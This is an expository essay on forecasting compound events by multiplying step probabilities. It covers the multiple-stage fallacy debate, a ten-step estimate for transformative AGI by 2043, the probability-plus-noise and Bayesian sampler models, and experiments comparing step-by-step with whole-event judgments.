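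Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to break down broad categories and compare possibilities described in similar detail, instead of comparing one specific diagnosis with everything else. For a chain of steps, this means asking how each step could fail and how it could still happen if the most obvious way were blocked. The forecaster can then see whether a low estimate reflects real obstacles or only a failure to think of other ways the step could happen.

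## The case that multiplying steps gives too low an answer

In the parcel example, a person who judged a strike step by step arrived at half the probability they might have given it directly. Yudkowsky argued in 2016 that step-by-step estimates often come out too low. By listing enough stages, a forecaster who commits this multiple-stage fallacy can make almost any event look unlikely, including one that then happens.

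Yudkowsky's main example was a forecast about Donald Trump. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver wrote that Trump would have to get through six stages to win the Republican nomination for president, and gave him at most a 50% chance at each. Multiplying these gives at most 2%, but Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky blamed such errors on failing to adjust each stage's probability for success at the earlier ones, being reluctant to give high probabilities, and not considering other routes to the outcome.

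### Judging later stages with earlier beliefs

By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages, and bettors on prediction markets put his chance of winning the nomination at 75%. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that Silver's figures imply only a 25% chance of passing both remaining stages.

Silver certainly knew he needed conditional probabilities, but Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had pictured the spring campaign using his beliefs from the summer before. If Trump had already won several states, that would mean Silver had been wrong about what Republican voters wanted, so he should have raised his estimates for the later stages too. Yudkowsky thought people find it hard to revise their beliefs far enough when a surprise is only hypothetical.

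Correcting this mistake doesn't make Trump a likely winner. If he had a 50% chance at each of the first four stages and a 75% chance of getting through the last two together, his overall chance was 4.7% instead of 1.6%. Silver's 2% could be right if the first four stages were harder than he thought, at about 40% each. Arbital accepts that Silver may have been right to give Trump a low chance in advance.

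The market price is also an imperfect test of Silver's August estimate, because by March traders knew Trump's margins of victory and which rivals remained. Silver had to average over all the ways Trump might pass four stages, including narrow wins that would have left him in a weak position.

Yudkowsky's other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of how likely cryonics was to work. Cryonics means preserving people at very low temperatures after death, in the hope that future technology can revive them. Yudkowsky called the estimate an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" of the fallacy.

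Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that he had estimated the chance of each thing going wrong given that nothing earlier on the list had. His figure for the cryonics organisation closing, for example, covered only cases in which society had not already collapsed. He had also tried to imagine the later world. If technology could simulate his brain, computers would probably be cheap, so he gave a low probability to the simulation being too expensive. But he agreed that imagining such a world is hard, and that this is a reason to take step-by-step predictions less seriously.

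In *Multiple stages of fallacy*, AronT (2023), a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, thought this difficulty was the main cause of the fallacy. AronT argued that people's beliefs about separate steps often come from the same general attitudes. Someone who expects technology to change gradually may doubt both that advanced AI will be hard to control and that it could seize power suddenly. If the first doubt turns out to be wrong, the attitude behind it is probably wrong too. But when people imagine that a step has happened, they tend to change only their belief about that step.

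AronT also argued that a forecaster should give some credit to whoever predicted the earlier steps. Suppose a trader bets against a different company three days in a row, for unrelated reasons, and loses each time. The trader should be more cautious about betting against a fourth, even without knowing what the other side had seen. Similarly, people who doubt an AI forecast are usually disagreeing with someone who finds it plausible, and that person's judgment of the fourth step deserves more weight if the first three happen.

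There is little evidence for this account. Reviewers of Carlsmith's report who gave one premise a high probability tended to do the same for others. AronT thought this illustrated the point but advised readers to put almost no trust in it. The pattern could just mean that some reviewers were more worried than others, and it can't show that any of them conditioned badly.

AronT also cited a mathematical result about an idealised reasoner. If a simple procedure generates a series of mutually consistent statements, and the reasoner assumes that all the statements so far are true, the probability it gives the next one approaches 100% as the series grows. The result describes what happens as the series gets very long, so it gives little guidance on a list of five or six steps.

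### Reluctance to give high probabilities

Yudkowsky also argued that people tend to choose middling probabilities. A forecaster who never goes above 80% for a single step can't get more than 11% for a list of ten, however likely the outcome is. Dividing a step into smaller ones shouldn't change its probability. If someone splits a step with a 60% chance into three equally likely parts, each part needs a probability of about 84%. A forecaster who thinks 84% sounds too confident and says 75% gets 42% for the whole step.

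High estimates can sound unreasonable even when they are right. Arbital suggests that the market's 75% estimate for Trump might have combined an 80% chance of winning enough delegates with a 90% chance of then getting through the party convention. Without the market price, many people would have called the 90% overconfident, especially if they had read that events people call 90% likely often happen less than 90% of the time.

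In *External Correspondence* (1982), the psychologist J. Frank Yates reported a related tendency. He asked 38 students and academics to predict the winners of 20 college basketball games, say how confident they were from 50% to 100%, and rate their knowledge of the teams as good, fair or poor. The less they thought they knew, the closer their forecasts were to 50%, with an average correlation of 0.65 between the two. Yates called this "collapsing".

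He had expected this because people who know little tend towards giving each outcome the same probability, and because they may want to avoid the embarrassment of, for example, giving rain a 2% chance and then seeing it rain.

Answering 50% is sensible for a person who has no information, but people's ratings of their own knowledge had almost no relation to how accurate their forecasts were. Home teams won 13 of the 20 games, or 65%, while people's forecasts gave them an average chance of about 51%. That error looks modest for one game, but it compounds when the chances are multiplied. If five games are independent, the home teams have a 12% chance of winning all five at 65% each, but only a 3.5% chance at 51% each.

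However, people in the same study were too extreme. Their forecasts varied about ten times as much as was justified by their slight ability to tell winners from losers. Fifteen of the 38 would have scored better by answering 50% every time. The numbers a forecaster multiplies may therefore be too close to 50% if they feel ignorant about each step, and too far from it if they feel well informed. Yates's participants were amateurs, and he thought professionals might be better at telling when they know something useful.

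A pull towards 50% lowers the product only when the steps are more likely than not, as with partition dependence. Silver's forecast is a poor example of this, because hedging towards 50% would make the probability of each unlikely stage too high. If his probabilities for Trump's later stages were too low, he more likely failed to update on Trump getting through the earlier ones.

Yudkowsky added that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages. Kaufman replied that he had wanted cryonics to work, and that before estimating he had decided what probability would persuade him to sign up. But he admitted that his first list had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure. So a person can overstate the chance of failure without wanting to, by giving several vague categories a moderate probability each.

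### Routes that skip a step

The product of the steps is the probability that every step on the list happens. Sometimes the outcome can happen without one of them, and a forecaster has to add those cases:

P(outcome) = P(outcome with every listed step) + P(outcome in any other way)

Multiplying the steps of one route leaves out any other routes to the same outcome. Silver's sixth stage was the "endgame", but Trump won enough delegates in the fifth, so he didn't have to survive a convention fight. If the product for one route is 2% and the other routes add up to 3%, the total is 5%. Unlike the other two problems, this one can only make the product too low, because leaving out a route never adds probability.

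The effect of leaving out other routes depends on how likely they are. Kaufman had assumed that revival would mean scanning a preserved brain and simulating it on a computer. Doctors might instead revive the body, but he put the chance of that below 0.1% because the chemicals that protect frozen tissue are toxic. He considered other proposed routes even less likely, so he saw no serious alternative to the one he had estimated.

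AronT thinks people generally overstate how much missing routes matter. Six steps that can each happen or not give 64 combinations, and in principle a forecaster would have to consider all of them, but most contribute little. AronT gave a fairly small probability to AI catastrophes in which one of Carlsmith's premises is false. The main exception was the premise that AI will be hard to align with human intentions, because people might lose control to a large network of AI systems even if each one were aligned.

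### The arithmetic and its inputs

Defenders of step-by-step estimates point out that the chain rule is a theorem, so if a product is too low, the individual estimates or the choice of steps must be wrong. Their point is compatible with Yudkowsky's explanation of what goes wrong, but it contradicts the claim that multiplication itself is a fallacy. Yudkowsky nevertheless advised people to avoid this style of reasoning entirely and called it "a doomed methodology".

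Kaufman disagreed because businesses use the same method successfully. To predict how many visitors to a website will buy something, a company estimates how many will open an account, how many of those will choose a product and how many of those will pay. Kaufman said such estimates do much better than guessing the overall rate, though he gave no figures. He also thought that working through the steps helps people avoid the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect plans to go better than they do.

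The comparison with a website is only partly convincing. A company can count how many people reached each step and how many of them continued, so its conditional probabilities come from data. Someone forecasting a nomination or the success of cryonics has to imagine people and technologies that don't exist yet, which is where Yudkowsky thinks the errors arise.

Two examples also can't show how often the method fails. Kaufman made this point in 2016 and asked readers for more cases, successful or not. In 2023, AronT still believed that the method gives systematically low answers but had not seen good evidence for it. Silver's forecast became a standard example because Trump won. If a forecaster correctly gives 50 candidates in different elections a 2% chance each, one of them should win on average. People will remember that one and forget the other 49. The cryonics estimate can't be checked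 yet, because nobody knows whether cryonics will work.

### Ten steps to transformative AGI

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) applied the method to advanced AI in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, which they wrote for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. They used the contest's definition of transformative AGI, which is roughly AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They divided its arrival by 2043 into ten steps and estimated the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

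| Step by 2043 | Chance, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI systems can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies make cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
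| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

Only three of the ten steps have a chance below 50%, but multiplying all ten gives 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave transformative AGI a 41% chance by 2100, so much of their doubt was about the deadline.

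Moderate changes to the step estimates greatly change the total. Doubling the odds at every step, which raises a 60% chance to 75% and a 16% chance to 28%, gives a total of 3.3%. Halving the odds gives 0.02%. The first total is about 160 times the second, although a reader might find either set of step estimates defensible.

The ten estimates have a geometric mean of about 58%. That mean would have to be 79% for their product to reach 10%, and 93% for it to reach 50%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that even exceeding 10% would require unreasonably high estimates. Yudkowsky argues that people are poor judges of when a high estimate is unreasonable. But that isn't evidence that any of these ten is too low, and someone who believes the product should be 50% still has to justify an average of 93% per step.

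In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, a critic called the argument "unnecessarily conjunctive" because progress in one area can make up for slow progress in another. Much better algorithms, for example, could reduce the need for cheap computing. The critic illustrated the point with five quantities that each have a 50% chance of being above average. Their sum also has a 50% chance of being above its own average, but the chance that all five are above average is only about 3%.

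One of the paper's authors replied that they had multiplied conditional probabilities, and that their unconditional estimates for some steps were far lower because progress towards AGI would speed up the rest. This answers the charge that they treated the steps as independent, but only partly answers the critic's example. Multiplying conditional probabilities correctly gives the chance that every step happens, but it leaves out cases where one step fails and exceptional progress elsewhere makes up for it. The critic did accept that the step on running costs allowed for algorithms much more efficient than the brain.

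The author and the critic also disagreed about whether AI could learn physical work fast enough. The author noted that self-driving cars were taking longer than teenagers to learn to drive, despite massive investment, because they need experience on real roads. The critic had already argued, in effect, that AI could learn to do research first and then use it to speed up the automation of physical work. The author agreed that this was possible but still expected the need for real-world experience to be a bottleneck.

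The author also said the learning step depends heavily on when the algorithms arrive. If they arrive in 2038, AI systems have only five years left to learn almost every human job. The author thought learning speed would not be an obstacle if the algorithms had existed in 2023. The 40% estimate therefore averages over early and late arrivals. A forecaster who learns that an early step has happened years ahead of the deadline should raise the estimates for many of the later ones, as Silver's readers should have done by March.

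The paper dates from June 2023, three months after the release of GPT-4. Its estimates for the algorithms, the speed of learning and the running costs are probably the most out of date, because software improves faster than companies can build robots, chip factories and power stations. If the algorithms and fast learning were now certain, the probabilities of the other eight steps would multiply to 1.7%. If low running costs were certain as well, the remaining seven would multiply to 10%.

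Even these figures are likely too low if the three steps happen early, because there would be more time and probably more money for robots and chips. But early success might alarm governments, which would lower the 70% chance of avoiding derailment by regulation. A forecaster updating the chain therefore has to reconsider every later step as well as setting the first three to 100%.

### When errors point the same way

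The estimate for a long chain will be far too low only if most of its step estimates are too low. If every step estimate is a tenth below its true value, such as 72% for a step that has an 80% chance, the product of five steps is 41% too low and the product of ten is 65% too low. If some estimates are too high and others too low, the errors partly cancel.

Yudkowsky gives reasons why the errors in the step estimates might be in the same direction. A person who hedges on one likely step will probably hedge on the next, and a mistaken general belief can lower the estimates for several steps at once. These reasons are weaker for a forecaster who has past data on each step, or whose steps are mostly unlikely. The product would be too high if the forecaster were overconfident in each step, or if the steps made each other less likely.

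Neither Yudkowsky nor AronT measured how large the error is on average, so there is no standard factor for raising a step-by-step estimate. Someone who thinks a particular estimate is too low has to say which steps should have higher probabilities or which other routes to the outcome the forecaster missed.

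## A noise model that predicts both errors

Yudkowsky thought that multiplying step-by-step estimates gives too low a result partly because people avoid high probabilities. Random memory errors could also lower people's estimates for likely events, and would raise their estimates for unlikely ones. *Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2014) proposes that people follow the rules of probability but misread some of the memories they rely on, a model it calls probability theory plus noise.

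### Counting with a faulty memory

In this model, a person estimates how often it rains by going through remembered days, counting the rainy ones and dividing by the total. Each time they check a day, there is a small chance, d, that they count a rainy day as dry or a dry day as rainy.

Suppose the person remembers 100 days, 20 of them rainy, and misreads one day in ten. On average, they correctly count 18 of the 20 rainy days and wrongly add 8 of the 80 dry ones, so their estimate is 26% instead of 20%. The same person would estimate 82% for weather that occurred on 90 of the days.

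For an event with true probability p, the average estimate is the share of real cases the person reads correctly plus the share of other cases they misread:

average estimate = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d

= (1 − 2d)p + d

The error is therefore d(1 − 2p). It is zero when p is one half, positive below that and negative above it. With d = 0.1, estimates for impossible events average 10% and estimates for certain ones average 90%. Asking more people doesn't reduce this error, because it is in the average itself.

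In this model, the "true" probability is the one the person would give if they read their memories perfectly. Unrepresentative memories are a separate source of error.

### How noise produces the fallacies

The person makes new mistakes each time they answer a question, so their estimates vary around the average. Suppose 5% of the people someone remembers are bank tellers and 4% are feminist bank tellers. With d = 0.1, the estimates average 14.0% and 13.2%. If the person goes through 100 memories, each estimate typically varies by about three percentage points, so they will give "feminist bank teller" a higher estimate than "bank teller" a little under 40% of the time.

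The fallacy should be most common when the conjunction is almost as likely as its less likely part. This happens when one part is unlikely, the other is likely, and the two tend to go together. If the true probabilities are far apart, random variation will rarely reverse their order.

The model also predicts that people will rank a disjunction below its likelier part about as often as they rank a conjunction above its less likely part, because the two differences in probability are equal.

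Noise also makes the separate estimates for an event's parts add up to more than the estimate for the whole. If an event with a 30% chance consists of three exclusive parts with a 10% chance each, the average estimates with d = 0.1 are 34% for the whole and 18% for each part, so the parts add up to 54%. In general, the excess for n parts is (n − 1)d. The average estimates that an event will and won't happen still add up to 100%, because noise raises one by as much as it lowers the other.

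Support theory explains the same pattern by what a description brings to mind. The Tel Aviv physicians' heart-attack estimates added up to 164% for four possible outcomes. For the noise model to produce that total, d would have to be 0.32, and then no average estimate could be below 32%. Yet the physicians' average estimate for the patient dying in hospital was 14%, so some of the excess must have come from something other than this kind of noise.

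### A sum that should come to zero

Costello and Watts tested the model with a rearranged version of the addition rule:

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

Noise multiplies each true probability by (1 − 2d) and then adds d. The sum adds two of the four estimates and subtracts the other two, so the d terms cancel. The sum should therefore average zero even if all four estimates are biased.

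In the first test, 83 people estimated how likely various kinds of weather were on a random day in Ireland. They judged single events such as "cloudy" and "cold", and combinations such as "cloudy and cold" and "cloudy or cold". Across 12 pairs of events, the sum averaged 0.66 on a 100-point scale. The same people rated the conjunction more likely than one of its parts in 49% of cases, and the disjunction less likely than one of its parts in 51%. Individual sums varied widely, with a standard deviation of 27 points, so the average does not describe a typical person's answers.

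The second test, with 66 students and nine pairs, fit the prediction less closely. The sum averaged −3.90, and another sum that should also have cancelled averaged +3.82. Costello and Watts emphasised that the two together averaged −0.01, but that average is near zero only because the two sums missed in opposite directions. Each was more than three standard errors from zero if all 594 answers are treated as independent, so the terms within each sum probably came close to cancelling but did not cancel exactly.

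The same students' estimates can also be used to measure the noise. The sum P(A and B) + P(A and not B) − P(A) should also be zero, but noise adds d to it. Four sums of this kind averaged between 22.5 and 26.5 points. Two others, to which noise adds 2d, averaged 48.7 and 52.7. A single value of d, about 0.25, fits all six, which is hard to explain unless something like a constant upward error affected each estimate.

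Costello and Watts also found that students with a higher estimated d committed the conjunction fallacy more often, with a correlation of 0.57. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they calculated d partly from the conjunction estimates. A student who rated conjunctions too high for any reason would have both a higher d and more fallacies. In the marble experiments, by contrast, the students who most consistently committed the fallacy gave the most stable answers when they repeated the task.

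The weighted average that Nilsson and colleagues tested can make the errors cancel, although Costello and Watts argued that shortcuts which ignore probability theory could not. If a person puts 80% of the weight on the lower probability for "and" and 80% on the higher one for "or", parts of 50% and 80% give 56% for "and" and 74% for "or". These add up to 130%, the same as the two parts. In *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* (2016), Costello and Watts acknowledged that averaging also predicts a sum of zero, so the first test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

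### Multiplying the steps or judging the whole

The formula also predicts how far off each way of estimating a compound event should be. The table below is an illustrative calculation with d = 0.1, not a published result. It assumes that a person judges each step's conditional probability directly, with the same noise as any other probability, and that errors on different steps are independent.

| Steps | True chance of all | Average when multiplying the steps | Average when judging the whole |
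|---|---|---|---|
| Five at 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Six at 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.11 |
| Three at 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.018 | 0.11 |

In the first case, the person judges each step at 0.82 instead of 0.9, so the product of the five estimates is far too low. The whole-event estimate is nearly right because the true chance is close to one half. In the second case, noise doesn't change the average estimate for any step, but it raises the whole-event estimate to about seven times the true chance. In the third case, noise raises both the step estimates and the whole-event estimate.

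As with partition dependence, multiplying the steps' estimated probabilities gives too low a result when the steps are more likely than not, and too high a result when they are unlikely. Judging the whole event directly overestimates its probability whenever that probability is below 50%, and the relative error is largest for rare events.

Both errors appear together in a long chain of likely steps, where each step's probability is above one half but the whole event's is below it. If each of ten steps has a true probability of 0.9, the true probability of the whole event is 0.35. The product of the noisy step estimates is 0.14, and the noisy whole-event estimate is 0.38. With twenty steps, the true probability is 0.12, the product is 0.02 and the whole-event estimate is 0.20. Two people with identical memories and equally good judgment could give answers that differ by a factor of ten because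 one judged the steps and the other judged the whole event.

### Ten points or ten times

Whether the person does better by multiplying or by judging the whole can depend on the measure of error. Absolute error is the difference between the estimate and the truth in percentage points, and ratio error is one divided by the other.

| Steps | Multiplying: points off | Multiplying: estimate ÷ truth | Whole: points off | Whole: estimate ÷ truth |
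|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five at 0.9 | −22 | 0.6 | −2 | 0.97 |
| Six at 0.5 | 0 | 1 | +10 | 7 |
| Three at 0.2 | +1 | 2.2 | +10 | 13 |

Across these three cases, multiplying misses by an average of 7.6 points and judging the whole by 7.1, so the two methods are about equally good when error is measured in points. Judging the whole is much worse when error is measured as a ratio, because one of its estimates is 13 times too high, while multiplying is never off by more than a factor of about 2.2.

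A ten-point error matters more when comparing rare hazards than when deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Suppose a regulator judges two hazards whose true chances are 0.8% and 8%. With d = 0.1, the average estimates are 10.6% and 16.4%, so a hazard that is ten times as likely looks only about one and a half times as likely. If the regulator divided a safety budget in proportion to these estimates, far too much would go to the rarer hazard.

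For a single bet with a fixed prize, percentage points are the better measure of error. A person who overestimates their chance of winning $1,000 by ten points could overpay for the ticket by up to $100, whether the true chance is 1% or 40%. Experiments that score answers by their average distance from the truth also treat these two errors as equal, so they hide much of what goes wrong with rare events.

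The formula is least believable for very rare events. With a constant d of 0.1, the average estimate can't fall below 10%, but many people give far lower answers. In the Istanbul experiment, the typical estimate for a break in diplomatic relations was 0.14%. When people know an event is rare, they may reason differently or misread fewer of their memories. The table shows the direction of the errors more reliably than their size.

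### Extra noise for conjunctions

The original model can't explain why 85% of people chose "feminist bank teller". If a conjunction's average estimate is never higher than that of its part, random variation can make the conjunction's estimate higher at most half the time. Costello and Watts at first argued that experiments without confusing wording usually find rates of around 50% or lower. In their 2016 paper, they instead changed the model to assume that people make more mistakes recognising "A and B" than A alone, because recognising both takes two decisions.

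This makes the pull towards one half stronger for conjunctions and disjunctions than for single events. Suppose d is 0.10 for "bank teller" and 0.15 for "feminist bank teller". The average estimate for bank tellers is still 14%, but the average for feminist bank tellers rises from 13.2% to 17.8%. Most people would then commit the fallacy.

Costello and Watts found some support for this in an experiment in which people saw sets of coloured shapes and estimated, for example, the chance that a randomly chosen one would be red, or a red square. The true chances for single features were 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and the average estimates were 0.31, 0.58 and 0.86. For conjunctions, the true chances were 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8, and the average estimates were 0.19, 0.50 and 0.80. The best-fitting d was 0.05 for single features and 0.09 for conjunctions.

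However, that fit predicts only 0.42 for the conjunction whose true chance is 0.4, and 0.75 for the one whose true chance is 0.8. Noise below the model's limit of 0.5 can't raise an average from 0.4 to 0.50 or keep it at 0.8, so people seem to have overestimated conjunctions for some other reason as well.

Costello and Watts also simulated an experiment by Fisk and Pidgeon with 29 conjunctions, in which fallacy rates ranged from 7% to 84%. The simulated rates correlated with the real ones at 0.95. Costello and Watts chose each conjunction's true probability to bring its simulated rate as close to the real one as the rules of probability allowed, and they described the result as showing what the model can match rather than as a prediction. Even so, for the pair with the highest rate, the simulation gave 66% instead of 84%. Simulated estimates for a conjunction exceeded those for both its parts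 in only 1.5% of cases, compared with 9.1% in the experiment.

If conjunctions have an extra 0.04 of noise, the whole-event estimates in the second and third rows of the first table rise from 0.11 to 0.15. The estimate for five steps at 0.9 barely changes. Extra noise therefore widens the gap between the two methods for rare outcomes.

### Added details that noise can't explain

*Noisy probability judgment, the conjunction fallacy, and rationality* (Crupi and Tentori, 2016) drew on recent experiments to challenge the model's account of the conjunction fallacy. The problem is that when two statements each add a different detail to the same claim, people sometimes rank them in the wrong order. For example, they think that Linda, if she is a bank teller, is more likely to own a coat than to be a feminist, but they might still rate "bank teller and feminist" as more likely than "bank teller and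 owns a coat".

Pulling every estimate towards one half can't do this, since it brings estimates closer together without changing their order. The result fits the theory that people report how strongly the evidence supports a statement. Costello and Watts replied that their model can match such results with suitable parameter values, because its formula for conditional probabilities is more complicated. In other experiments, the fallacy became less common as support for the added detail increased, which is evidence against the support theory of the fallacy.

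The noise model also doesn't explain why naming asthma and flu as examples lowered students' estimates for death from natural causes. Under the model, a person counts memories and misreads a few, so their average estimate should be the same with or without the examples. The examples may have lowered estimates by determining which memories students thought of first.

### Hedging instead of misreading

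The same formula can describe a sensible adjustment instead of a mistake. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, proposed that people think of a few cases, from memory or imagination, and then adjust for the small number. For example, someone who has hit a coconut with their only throw would be unwise to conclude that they will always hit it.

In their model, a person adds a small number β of imaginary successes and the same number of imaginary failures to the N cases they thought of:

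estimate = (successes + β) / (N + 2β)

With β = 1, the thrower's estimate is 2/3 instead of 100%. The average estimate follows the noise formula exactly, with d = β/(N + 2β). A person who thinks of eight cases and adds one success and one failure has a d of 0.1, as in the table. The d of 0.25 in the weather experiment would mean that people thought of only two cases. Estimates of conjunctions are pulled more strongly toward 50% because people have more to check in each case, so they think of fewer cases.

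This adjustment makes individual estimates more accurate on average when the sample is small and the imaginary cases reflect a reasonable prior belief. But the estimates are incoherent, because the person makes the same adjustment to the whole and to each part. Someone who multiplies ten estimates also multiplies ten adjustments, so a forecaster could be right to hedge on each step and still get a bad answer for the chain.

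The average estimate for a single event or a conjunction is the same whether people misread their memories or hedge their estimates, but the two explanations suggest different remedies. Thinking of more cases should reduce hedging that comes from having thought of only a few, but it won't reduce the bias of someone who misreads a tenth of their memories.

### Judging a step given the earlier ones

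The table assumes, as Zhu and colleagues do, that people judge "B given A" the same way they judge any single event, but only among cases where A has happened. Costello and Watts instead suppose that a person searches memory for cases of A, then counts how many are also cases of B, and can make mistakes at both stages.

The difference is large when A is rare. Suppose that in 100 remembered cases, A happened in 10 and B in 20, and that B happened in 9 of the 10 cases of A, so the true chance of B given A is 90%. With d = 0.1, the person will on average count 18 cases as A, half of them by mistake. B is rare in the mistaken cases, so the average estimate of B given A is about 51%. Zhu and colleagues' formula gives 82%.

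This would explain why forecasters find it hard to imagine that unlikely earlier steps have succeeded, as Yudkowsky suspected of Silver, because their estimate for the later step includes cases in which the earlier one never happened. However, the product isn't necessarily too low, because the person in this example also overestimates A, at 18% instead of 10%. Multiplying 18% by 51% gives 9.2%, close to the true 9%. With the other formula, the product is 15%. When the steps are independent, both formulas give the same averages, so the table holds for either.

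The evidence on conditional probabilities is mixed. *A model of conditional probability judgment* describes an experiment that strongly supported the noise model, including its prediction that errors cancel in certain sums. Zhu and colleagues thought that the events in earlier experiments were too weakly related to reveal a difference between the noise model and their own, so they asked 59 people about two closely related pairs, "icy" and "frosty", and "normal" and "typical". The noise model predicted that eight sums would average zero, but seven did not, and all seven differed in the direction Zhu and colleagues had predicted. Their model also fit the average answers of 40 people best, compared with 18 for the noise model.

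They also asked 84 people about less closely related events, such as "cold" and "rainy". This time the sums were close to zero, as the noise model predicts, but the sampling model still fitted the average answers of 52 people better. When they compared the full spread of each person's answers, the noise model did about as well as the sampling model, or better, provided the models allowed for people using large samples. Zhu and colleagues add that if the noise model adopted their treatment of conditional probabilities, the two models' average predictions would be identical. The results therefore support the formula in the table better than they support either explanation for it.

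The formula may also not apply to every kind of forecast. Costello and Watts (2018), in *Probability Theory Plus Noise*, distinguish between estimating how often something happens and drawing a conclusion from evidence. They argue that noise pulls frequency estimates towards the middle of the scale but pushes conclusions from evidence away from it. A forecaster who recalls how often similar plans have succeeded may therefore give likely steps too low a probability. One who reasons from evidence about a particular plan may instead be too confident in each step and get a product that is too high.

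## Experiments comparing whole-event and step-by-step estimates

The noise model's predictions about multiplying steps and judging the whole come from a formula. To test which method does better, researchers need both kinds of estimate on questions whose answers they know or will soon learn. Few have done this for probabilities, though more have done it for quantities, such as the number of car accidents in a year.

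Step-by-step estimates are clearly more accurate when people know the probability of each step. The chance of drawing two aces in a row from a pack of cards is 4/52 × 3/51, or about 0.45%, and hardly anyone could guess that directly. The comparison is harder when people also have to estimate the probability of each step.

### Forecasts of real events

Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988) ran the experiment closest to forecasting, reported in *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability*. They asked 36 students for the probabilities of real events, such as the pound falling below one dollar within two months. The students judged compound events as wholes, and also judged the chance of one event and the chance of another given the first. From the component judgements, the researchers calculated a second set of forecasts for the same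 compound events, using the chain rule for "A and B" and the addition rule for "A or B".

The calculated forecasts were no better than the whole-event ones in calibration or resolution. Forecasts are well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and resolution is how well forecasts separate the events that happen from those that don't. The students also forecast compound events about as well as single ones, which the researchers had not expected. The researchers concluded that people may judge complex events as well directly as by splitting them up.

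This is some evidence against the idea that splitting a forecast makes it more accurate, but 36 students are too few to rule out a moderate difference. Similar calibration scores also don't mean the methods made the same errors, since the whole-event forecasts could have been too high by as much as the calculated ones were too low.

Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, accept that splitting a problem into parts makes people's probabilities more coherent, but found little evidence that it makes them better calibrated. In Wright's 1988 experiment, the more coherent students were not significantly better calibrated. They suggest that splitting might not help because, if people's estimates for the parts share a bias, multiplying magnifies it. The researcher may also divide the problem differently from how the forecaster thinks about it, so the parts are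 no easier to judge than the whole. They therefore advise letting forecasters divide a problem in their own way, or judge it as a whole if they are more comfortable doing so.

### Spinners with measurable chances

In Fischhoff's spinner experiment, the right answers are known, and the same people judged both single spinners and sets of three. His report doesn't multiply the single-spinner estimates together, but readers can do so from the published averages. The table uses sets of three identical spinners and the group that saw them without a prize or story.

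| Chance for each spinner | True chance of all three | Average estimate for one spinner | That estimate multiplied three times | Average estimate for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 48.5% | 11.4% | 31.3% |
| 25% | 1.6% | 24.3% | 1.4% | 11.3% |
| 12.5% | 0.20% | 12.3% | 0.19% | 8.0% |

Multiplying the step estimates gives a result within about 10% of the truth in every row. The whole-event estimate is two and a half times too high in the first row and about 40 times too high in the last. Averaging across people hides individual mistakes, so a typical person who multiplied their own estimates would do less well, but the difference between the two methods is still very large.

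People estimated small chances reasonably well when they didn't have to combine probabilities. When Fischhoff showed them a single spinner with a 0.2% chance of landing in the black, they estimated 0.7% on average, compared with 8.0% for three spinners with the same combined chance. He concluded that officials should avoid explaining a small risk as a series of more likely events, because readers who combine the events in their heads will overestimate it. This doesn't rule out officials doing the multiplication for them.

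People still overestimated the chance of compound events when the problem came with a realistic story. Another 115 people read that the spinners stood for a landfill leaking, the leaked chemicals reaching them or someone else, and that person becoming ill. When the true chances were 12.5%, 1.6% and 0.2%, their average estimates were 30%, 14% and 8%. Estimates also ran high when 43 people made up their own unrelated events to match given probabilities, such as a political event with a 25% chance. For three events that together had a 0.2% chance, their average estimate was 13%.

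Fischhoff also ran the task in reverse. He gave people blank spinners and asked them to colour three so that the chance of all three landing on black was 25%. On average they coloured about 38% of each spinner, which gives a combined chance of less than 6%. For a target of 0.2%, they coloured about 3% of each, which gives 0.003%.

This matters for forecasters who begin with an overall figure and then write down steps that seem to fit it. Someone who believes an event has a 25% chance might give each of three steps 38%, which multiply to about 5%, even though they have no particular reason to be pessimistic about any step. If the steps were chosen this way, their product is derived from the overall figure, with distortion, and shouldn't be used to correct it.

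### Reasoning through stages

In most forecasts, unlike with spinners, what happens at one stage changes the chances at the next. Psychologists in the early 1970s studied this as multi-stage or cascaded inference. Schum (1973) described it as a chain of events, often a long one, that connects what someone can observe to the hypothesis they care about.

One idea from this period is the subject of Gettys, Kelly and Peterson (1973), in *The best guess hypothesis in multistage inference*. The best guess hypothesis is that people pick the likeliest answer at one stage and then treat it as certain at the next. Suppose someone wants to know whether a foreign city has more than a million people. They think there is a 60% chance that it is the country's largest city, a 90% chance of a million people if it is, and a 40% chance if it isn't. The right answer is a weighted average:

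0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70

A person who settles on "it's the largest" and forgets the doubt will say 90%. In a chain of steps that must all happen, a person with the same habit would leave out the probabilities of the likely early steps, so their estimate for the whole chain would be too high.

Writing down both possibilities prevents this. Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996) tested this method in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, using 32 general-knowledge questions with graduate business students. For each question, they chose a related event, asked the students for conditional probabilities, and combined these mathematically. They then compared the results with the students' direct estimates.

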